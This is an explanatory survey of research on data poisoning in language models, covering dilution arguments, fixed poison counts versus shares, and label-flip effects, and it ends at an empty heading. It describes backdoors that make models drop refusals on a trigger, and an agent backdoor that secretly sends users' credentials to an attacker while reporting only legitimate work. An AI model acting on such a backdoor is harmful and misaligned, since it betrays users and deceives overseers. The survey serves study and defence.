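# How the Size and Diversity of Training Data Affect Data Poisoning in Pretrained Language Models

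## Pretraining, fine-tuning and poisoned data

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves worse or does what an attacker wants. Language models are vulnerable to it in both phases of training. Developers first pretrain them on an enormous body of text, mostly from the open web, then fine-tune them on a small set of examples that people often write or label by hand. The harm a poisoned example does may depend on how much other text is in the training data and how varied that text is.

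### Two phases of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Pretraining sets these weights. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a corpus, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. Nobody has to label the corpus, because the correct next tokens are already in the text. By the end of pretraining, the weights encode grammar, facts and many features of text that are useful for other tasks. These internal features are the model's pretrained representation.

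Pretraining corpora vary widely in size. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues trained two Japanese models from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens each (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 300 billion tokens for Pythia, a suite of open research models, about 1.8 trillion for Meta's Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents a small model for South African languages whose corpus has under four billion tokens. Afrikaans makes up 65% of that corpus, while isiNdebele has 818,549 tokens (0.02%), about as much text as a handful of novels.

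Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, which the developer chooses to teach the model a task, such as sorting reviews, or a behavior, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and most published fine-tuning sets are roughly that size. Liu and colleagues used 450,000 labelled documents to teach a small pretrained model to score web pages for educational value. Sets of a few hundred examples are also common.

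Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

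The few weights that LoRA adds can easily store a dataset of ordinary size, such as a few thousand examples, presumably including any poisoned ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind only when the dataset exceeds what the added weights can store.

### Noise, untargeted corruption and backdoors

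The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands over a tampered version. The review calls this model poisoning. Questions about dataset size mainly concern data poisoning, where the attacker supplies some examples and somebody else trains on them in the usual way, along with many examples the attacker never touched.

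Suppose a shop fine-tunes a pretrained model on 1,000 customer reviews, half labelled positive and half negative, to sort new reviews by sentiment.

Some labels are wrong without anyone intending harm. For example, an annotator might skim the sarcastic review "Great, another charger that lasted a week" and mark it positive. Such mistakes are accidental noise. Pretraining corpora also contain accidental faults, which *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) sorts by effect: duplicated passages encourage memorisation, garbled or mismatched text weakens performance on later tasks, test questions that leak into the training data make the evaluation unreliable, and uneven coverage makes a model worse at rare subjects. The paper uses the term "inheritance" because a fine-tuned model can carry over such faults from a corpus that its user never saw.

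Now suppose a competitor gets access to the file and flips the labels on 300 reviews. The classifier becomes less accurate across the board, and the errors appear without any special input. This is untargeted corruption, which NIST calls availability poisoning when it is deliberate. NIST notes that simple label flipping may need a large percentage of the data to work, and that such an attack can usually be detected from the large drop in ordinary performance metrics.

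A label flipped by an attacker looks the same in the data as one flipped by mistake, but the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Random errors tend to cancel out. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) take it as established that modern neural networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise, while a tiny amount of adversarial noise can make them learn specific mistakes. An experiment that flips labels at random therefore reveals little about an attack that flips the most damaging ones.

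Most poisoning research on language models studies a specific kind of mistake called a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds the words "blue heron" to 20 negative reviews in a set of 1,000 and labels them positive. The classifier still learns its job from the other 980 reviews, but it also learns to treat "blue heron" as a sign of a positive review. It then labels even a furious review positive if it contains that phrase, which is called the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact, from label flipping, which degrades performance overall. According to the survey, a trigger in text can be a token, a sentence or a style of writing.

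NIST's taxonomy also includes attacks that fall between untargeted corruption and backdoors, such as subpopulation poisoning. In this attack, the attacker damages the model's predictions for one kind of input, such as all reviews of children's shoes, without using a trigger. The number of poisoned samples required grows with the size of the subpopulation. Attacking a group with little data therefore takes fewer poisoned samples, and accidental noise concentrated in such a group could do similar damage.

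### How researchers measure the damage

Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves correctly on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate is how often it shows the attacker's behaviour on inputs containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs containing something that resembles the trigger ("blue herring", in the shop's case). A low near-trigger accuracy means the backdoor often activates without the real trigger, which makes it easier to notice.

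The figures below are invented. They show what the shop might see if it tested four versions of its classifier on fresh reviews.

| Training set of 1,000 reviews | Clean accuracy | Negative reviews with "blue heron" that come out positive | Negative reviews with "blue herring" that come out negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| 30 accidental errors | 91% | 9% | 91% |
| 300 flipped labels | 78% | 22% | 78% |
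| 20 reviews with the trigger | 92% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who checks only clean accuracy would catch the flipped labels but miss the backdoor. The attack success rates in the third column can also mislead. The classifier with 300 flipped labels has a rate of 22% even though it has no backdoor, because it gets 22% of negative reviews wrong. An attack success rate is meaningful only when compared with the same figure for an unpoisoned model.

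Accuracy suits a classifier, which gives one answer from a short list. For a model that writes free text, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores very high. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, then compared the perplexity of what the models wrote with and without it. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor, and their successful attacks exceeded 200.

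An average error rate can hide differences between groups, so some studies also report the gap in error between them. If the shop's classifier errs on 8% of reviews in standard English and 20% of reviews in a regional dialect, the gap is 12 percentage points, but the overall error rate will stay close to 8% when dialect reviews are rare. Gaps exist even without poisoning. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, lost about 18% of its accuracy when medical questions were in languages other than English. To show that corruption harms one group more than another, a study therefore has to show that the gap widened.

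### Poison count and poison share

Twenty of the shop's 1,000 reviews carry the trigger, so the poison count is 20 and the poison share is 2%. If the shop collects 99,000 more clean reviews, the count is still 20 but the share falls to 0.02%. To keep the share at 2%, the attacker would need to have poisoned 2,000 of the 100,000 reviews.

The number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data can give very different impressions of the same attack. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for their largest, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents were enough to poison both models, although the shares alone would suggest that the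 larger model was about twenty times safer. Many studies report only a share, which has to be converted to a number of documents before the results can be used to judge the effect of dataset size. The conversion depends on whether the share is of tokens or of documents, since long poisoned documents make up a larger share of the tokens.

### Size and diversity

Corpus size is the number of examples or tokens. Data diversity is how much the examples differ in task, format, wording, source, topic or language variety. The two often increase together, since a bigger web crawl usually reaches more kinds of page, but either can increase without the other. For example, 1,000 requests that are each for a different task are much more diverse than 100,000 paraphrases of "please summarise this email".

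Unlike size, diversity has no obvious unit, and a corpus can be varied in one respect and uniform in another. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Llama 3's pretraining mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. This mix covers a broad range of subjects but a narrow range of languages. The South African corpus covers many languages but contains almost no isiNdebele. To evaluate a claim that "diverse data" protects against poisoning, readers therefore need to know which kind of diversity the researchers varied and whether they held size fixed.

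### Who can change the data

Anyone who publishes on the web can in principle put text into a pretraining corpus. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content, so whoever owns an address on the day of the download controls what the developer receives. Carlini and colleagues estimated that buying lapsed domain names for US$60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a malicious edit that is live at the time of a snapshot remains in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined.

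The Wikipedia percentages don't account for rate limits or account bans, so a real attacker would very probably poison a smaller share. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison two of the image datasets and found none. Six of the datasets in their study now come with cryptographic fingerprints, which downloaders can use to check that an image has not changed.

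Wikipedia, however, is a very small part of a modern corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora. In simulation, about 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them then passed the filters that developers use to discard poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the open corpus whose filters they used. Advertisements, which also place outsiders' text on other people's pages, did not get through. The estimate rests on one filtering pipeline, and the researchers posted nothing on live sites.

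Fewer people handle fine-tuning data than pretraining data, but each handles a larger share of it. Souly and colleagues say an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write many of the examples, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Annotators also control the labels, and anyone who publishes a shared dataset controls everything in it. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 public datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face alone.

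The annotator can also be a language model. One assigned all 450,000 labels in the set that Liu and colleagues used to fine-tune their page-scoring model, which then rated 24.5 billion web documents as candidates for pretraining. A consistent error in a fairly small fine-tuning set could therefore bias the selection of a very large corpus.

A small fine-tuning set has fewer good examples to outweigh the same few bad ones, and a uniform set contains little that contradicts them, so poisoning might do more damage in either case. What the model learned in pretraining might make up for a small fine-tuning set, or might help it learn the poisoned behavior faster. Dataset size might also affect backdoors quite differently from a general loss of accuracy. Does a small or uniform corpus make poisoning more harmful, and for which kinds of harm?

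## Corpus size: the number of poisoned examples and their share

Corruption that lowers a model's general quality tends to do less harm in a larger corpus, where more clean data dilutes the same number of poisoned examples. This pattern does not hold for the simple backdoors on which researchers have tested it most thoroughly. Researchers who studied pretraining used to build the assumption of dilution into their experiments. As Souly and colleagues point out, they gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, however large the model.

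### The dilution argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training averages over examples. Each example pulls the weights in some direction, and the finished model reflects the average pull.
2. The pull of the poisoned examples is therefore proportional to their share of the data.
3. More clean data lowers that share.

It follows that larger corpora are safer, and that an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples when the corpus is ten times larger.

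Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, put the averaging into a formula. Write $\varepsilon$ for the poison share, $L_P(\theta)$ for the average error on clean text of a model with weights $\theta$, and $L_Q(\theta)$ for its average error on poisoned text. Training on the mixture looks for the weights that minimise

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_P(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_Q(\theta).$$

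Without poison, training would end at the weights $\theta_0$ where the clean error is lowest. The clean error is flat at that point, so the only slope there comes from the poison. It equals $\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the slope of the poisoned error. The weights slide down this slope until the clean error, which rises as they leave $\theta_0$, pushes back equally hard. If $H$ is the curvature of the clean error, they come to rest at

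$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g.$$

The model's weights shift in proportion to the share of poisoned examples in the training data. The extra error on clean text grows with the square of that shift, so cutting the share to a tenth should cut the extra error to a hundredth.

When Halder and colleagues pretrained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage shrank with the corrupted share $\varepsilon$, but not in proportion to its square. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text fitted $C\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. For untargeted corruption, the dilution argument is therefore right that a smaller share does less damage, but wrong about how quickly the damage falls.

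The derivation assumes that the clean error rises in every direction away from $\theta_0$, and backdoors can break this assumption. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, the clean error hardly depends on what the model writes after it. The curvature is then close to zero in the direction that changes this output, so $H^{-1}$ is very large there, and a tiny share of poisoned examples could in principle move the weights a long way.

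Training also averages over one batch at a time, not the whole corpus, and updates the weights after each batch. For a given batch size, a poisoned document makes up the same share of its batch's average whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Extra clean data adds batches without poison, and these reduce the poison's effect only if they undo what the model learned from the poisoned batches.

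### Pretraining with a fixed count

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the corpus grew, so their share fell. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus size, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

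The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team tested every model on 300 prompts.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 and 500 for every model and every corpus size. Models with the same poison count also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training. At any given stage, they had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents, although the 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the models' ranges of results overlapped throughout training.

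These results rule out proportional dilution. The largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, so if the smallest needed more than 100 poisoned documents, the largest should have needed more than 4,300. In fact, 250 were enough. The threshold may still rise slowly with corpus size. The team tested only three counts, which would not reveal a rise from just over 100 documents in the smallest corpus to just under 250 in the largest. The paper's title calls the number "near-constant", which is a fair description.

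A more serious worry is that the larger corpora were used to train larger models. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and earlier work by Bowen and colleagues found them more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues allow that a larger corpus could dilute the poison while the larger model's faster learning cancels the effect. Their runs with half and double the usual data are the best check on this, because they change the corpus while the model stays the same. Those runs show no clear dilution either, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes, and only for the two smaller models. A developer who scales up model and data together can ignore whether dilution is absent or canceled out. The difference matters more to one who trains a small model on a very large corpus, which is common because small models are cheap to run.

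### Share, batches and clean text before and after the poison

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied the details by resuming training of the existing 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint saved about halfway through. They also used a new backdoor, which was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

One set of runs continued training for 300 more steps with poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. At lower shares, the backdoor took longer to appear because it took more steps, and more clean text, to reach a given number of poisoned examples. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had about the same attack success rate regardless of share.

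The amount of clean text before the poison made no difference either. The team took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each on batches of only poison, at the same learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

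How the poison was spread over batches had a small effect. When poison made up a larger share of each poisoned batch (the team tried 10%, 25% and 50%), the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates that include poison, so examples packed into one batch each contribute less. This is consistent with training averaging within batches. It also means that the number of poisoned examples may be a stand-in for the number of poisoned updates. In an attack on a web-sized corpus, the two numbers would be nearly the same because the poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

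Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoor. Its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a pace that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. How much of a backdoor remains after later training is therefore a separate question from how many examples it takes to create one. When poison arrives steadily throughout training, as it did in the runs from scratch, each new poisoned document renews the effect before it fades.

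### Fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning tests dilution better because researchers can vary the amount of data without changing the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data had very little effect.

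The team fitted a formula to these results, with $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples and $n$ for the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

For the success rate to stay the same as $n$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ must stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3. Since $0.86^{3.4}$ is about 3/5, the attacker needs between three and four extra poisoned examples to offset this hundredfold increase in data. The formula therefore implies a small amount of dilution. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this formula is no guide to datasets outside the range they tested.

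They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch from English to German, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered far more than the size of the dataset. On 1,000 examples, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

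Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a different backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain a chosen word. They put between 5 and 250 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and tested models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The attack's success rose sharply and levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples. The size of the dataset or the model made little difference.

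Both experiments on harmful requests have the same weakness. Their training sets contained harmless conversations, poisoned requests that the model answers, and ordinary harmful requests that it refuses. Of the clean examples, the refusals most directly contradict the backdoor, but both teams always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples and increased only the number of harmless conversations. These runs show that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute the poison, but they don't show what a hundred times more refusals would do. The language-switching runs on GPT-3.5 partly address this question, because every clean example there was a question with an English answer, which is the behavior the backdoor overrides. Adding a hundred times more of those examples made little difference.

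One result from the Llama runs does look like dilution. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them to succeed on models that had first trained on 10,000 harmless examples than on models that had first trained on 1,000. They have no good explanation for this. In practice, developers shuffle their data, so the poisoned examples would rarely arrive all at once.

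### An agent that leaks credentials

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to act as an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor activates once the date in the system message reaches a chosen year. The agent then adds a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker, and mentions only the legitimate work in its reply.

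Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A backdoor counted as installed if it activated on at least 90% of inputs with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, even where they made up about 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Even then, four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their random seed, ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell whether the backdoor had been installed.

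Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not, and that a bigger clean corpus gives no protection. Their results by share, however, don't look like the results of an irrelevant variable:

| Poison share | Runs | Runs with the backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0 (0%) |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
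| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

The dip between 35% and 45%, which the team emphasizes, could easily be due to chance, since that row has only 17 runs. Otherwise the backdoor installs more often as the share rises, likely because count and share rose together in this experiment. No run had more than 3,181 clean examples, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the data. Testing the dilution argument requires many poisoned examples at a low share, such as 2,000 among 200,000 clean ones. No run came near that, and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

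In these runs, several hundred poisoned examples failed to implant the backdoor even when they made up nearly half the data, so a high share is not enough. A fine-tuning set of 700 examples would presumably be too small for this attack to work at all, at least with the two passes over the data that the team used.

Clean data also helped the attacker by making backdoors more selective, because a model needs clean examples to learn when to behave normally. Of the 36 backdoors installed with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 went off on no more than 2% of ordinary inputs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With 795 clean examples, the median model sent off credentials in 94% of ordinary conversations, which any user who checked the commands would notice. With 3,181, it did so in 0.3%.

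### Evidence that the count is not always small, or not what matters

Some attacks need far more poisoned examples. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two answers. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chat model to earn high scores. They found that the attacker had to poison roughly 5% of the preference data for the backdoor to work in the finished chat model. That is 1,000 comparisons in a set of 20,000, well above the 50 or so examples that suffice in ordinary fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that the poisoned data affects the chat model indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

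However, the 5% figure comes from a dataset of one size, so it doesn't show whether an attacker would need 5% of a larger or smaller dataset or the same number of comparisons. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of attacks on fine-tuning and preference data, including this one, did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

A harder case for the constant-count result comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models from scratch on corpora with poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor should make the agent run an attacker's command when it meets the trigger. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, which is a generous measure. These are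 the results for low poison counts, after all training:

| Poisoned documents | Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Poison share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 to 4 billion (five runs) | 15 to 100 billion | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | 0.0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion (two runs) | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.0% and 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 0.0% |
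| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

So 250 documents, which were enough to make a model write gibberish, had no effect here. But the experiments differ in three ways. Running a particular command in the middle of a task is harder to learn than producing random tokens. The documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens each (calculated from the shares and corpus sizes) against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them held only about an eighth as much poisoned text. Finally, Hu and colleagues measured success after three further rounds of clean training, while the gibberish tests came straight after pretraining. The models may never have learned the backdoor, or they may have lost it later.

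The runs with 50,000 documents fit neither explanation. If the share decided the outcome, the smallest model should have done worst, since its share was the highest, whereas all three should have done about equally badly if the count decided it. However, each row is a single run, and single runs are unreliable. With the same kind of trigger at a 0.1% share, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

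The type of trigger also made a large difference. At that 0.1% share, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model averaged 10.5% with a rare string of symbols as the trigger and 92.7% with an ordinary-looking file path. Any threshold for this behaviour must therefore also depend on the trigger.

Graf and colleagues provide the best sign that share can matter for a targeted change. They tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. They fixed the share of poisoned tokens at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% and trained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The corpora grew with the model, from about 2.6 billion to 52 billion tokens, so at a given share the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If only the count mattered, the shift in preference after pretraining should have grown too, but it stayed roughly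 stable, particularly at the higher shares.

The difference may arise because a web corpus contains ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus, and a larger corpus contains more of it. This clean text competes with the poison, which can't happen when the trigger is a string nobody else uses. The experiment doesn't confirm this, however. The poison in every run came from the same 40 passages, so a larger corpus repeated them more often without adding new material. The effect may have levelled off because further repetition stopped adding to it. Model size also changed with corpus size.

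Even for backdoors with a trigger, no single number of poisoned examples applies to every case. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern in which ones worked. A backdoor that made models misclassify text had a success rate at or near 100% in models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that most readily learned to stop refusing. A backdoor that steered the sentiment of answers worked at 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, but its success rate collapsed at 7 billion and 70 billion. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 72-model study, limits its summary of the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". For a given behaviour, model and learning rate, the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant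 as the corpus grows, but it can change a great deal when any of those three change.

### Fixed share compared with fixed count

Whether a small corpus is easier to poison than a large one depends on what the attacker can control. Suppose a backdoor needs about 50 poisoned examples, as in the simple fine-tuning attacks.

| Size of fine-tuning set | Poisoned examples at a 1% share | Share made up by 50 poisoned examples |
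|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

When the poisoned share is fixed, a larger dataset is more exposed, contrary to the dilution argument. An attacker with 1% of the data has 10 examples in the smallest set, which is too few, and 1,000 in the largest, which is 20 times what the backdoor needs. A fixed share is also realistic. If one of twenty annotators is malicious and each labels an equal part of the data, that annotator controls 5% of it at any size. Someone who posts comments across the web likewise gets more documents into a larger crawl. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempted comments end up in the training data, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. If the developer then kept a random tenth of that data, only about 25 of the poisoned documents would remain.

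When the number of poisoned examples is fixed, corpora of different sizes are about equally exposed to simple backdoors, within the ranges that researchers have tested. An attacker who publishes one small dataset that developers mix into their own contributes a fixed number of poisoned examples. Small corpora have an advantage in this case because people can check them more easily. If 50 of 1,000 examples were poisoned, a reviewer who read 100 at random and recognised poison on sight would have a more than 99% chance of finding some. If 50 of 100,000 were poisoned, the chance would be about 5%.

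Adding clean data reduces the damage from untargeted corruption when the number of poisoned examples is fixed, because it lowers their share. A small corpus is therefore harmed more than a large one by the same number of poisoned examples. If their share is fixed, size alone gives much less protection. This reasoning about dilution doesn't carry over to backdoors.

The same number of poisoned documents can make up very different shares of different pretraining corpora. The 250 documents that made up 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token corpus would make up 0.42% of a specialist corpus of 100 million tokens, such as medical or legal text. Under the dilution argument, the specialist corpus would be 2,600 times as vulnerable, while under the constant-count result it would be no more vulnerable. Neither prediction is reliable here, because the smallest corpus in the gibberish experiments had 6 billion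 tokens, far more than 100 million. The poison would also be a noticeable part of the specialist corpus, and a model trained only on that corpus might learn too little for a backdoor to matter much.

The effect of poisoning on the largest corpora is just as uncertain. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as the largest corpus in the gibberish experiments. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that size, they would make up about 27 billionths of the tokens. The fine-tuning tests of simple backdoors described here used sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but many developers use only a few hundred. The tests of an agent that leaks credentials used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples.

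## Accuracy lost to untargeted corruption

No clean review contains "blue heron", so nothing in the data contradicts the shop's backdoor, however many reviews the set holds. But if someone marks an ordinary complaint about a dead charger as positive, the correct labels on other complaints about dead chargers contradict it, and the classifier will tend to learn whichever label is more common. The damage from flipped labels therefore depends on the share of corrupted examples and on how many examples the classifier can average over.

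### A majority vote

Suppose the training set contains several copies of the same case, each with its own label, and the classifier adopts the more common label. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, then among $n$ copies (an odd number) the wrong label wins with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,\eta^{k}(1-\eta)^{n-k}.$$

With 30% of labels flipped and five copies, there is a 13.2% chance that exactly three labels are wrong, a 2.8% chance that four are, and a 0.2% chance that all five are. The classifier therefore learns the wrong answer about 16% of the time. With 51 copies, this falls to about 0.1%.

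| Copies of the case | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 50% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| 51 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 7% | 50% | 93% |

If the shop accepts a wrong majority in 1% of cases, it can tolerate about 10% flipped labels with five copies and about a third with 51. A small data set therefore loses accuracy at a share of flipped labels that a large one can tolerate. At 50%, the majority is equally likely to be right or wrong however many copies there are. Above 50%, adding more data with the same share of flipped labels makes a wrong majority more likely.

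Real reviews differ, so the relevant number is how many are similar enough for the classifier to treat alike. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the majority label, which this example does not account for.

The example also assumes that the flips are random. Suppose the shop's 1,000 reviews consist of 200 cases with five copies each. If 300 labels are flipped at random, about 33 cases end up with the wrong majority label. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip could put three flips on each of 100 cases and corrupt all 100. With 51 copies of each case, random flips at the same 30% share would corrupt almost no cases. The attacker would need 26 flips per case, so the same share, now 3,060 flips, would corrupt 117 cases, while the original 300 flips would corrupt only 11. A larger set therefore protects against random errors even when their share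 stays the same, but it protects against this attacker only if the number of flips stays roughly the same.

For random flips, there is a simple formula for the amount of useful data that remains. A clean label moves the tally one vote towards the right answer. A label that is wrong 30% of the time moves it by only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 votes on average. The number of examples needed to pick out a signal grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength, so each noisy label is worth 0.4², or 0.16, of a clean one. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, write this as

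$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,(1-2\eta)^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of clean examples that would be equally useful. At a 30% flip rate, the shop's 1,000 reviews are worth 160 clean ones. Another 1,000 reviews with the same flip rate would bring the total to 320. Another 1,000 clean reviews would cut the flip rate to 15% and bring it to 980. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the derivation assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects the training for it.

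### Fine-tuning data that is more than half poisoned

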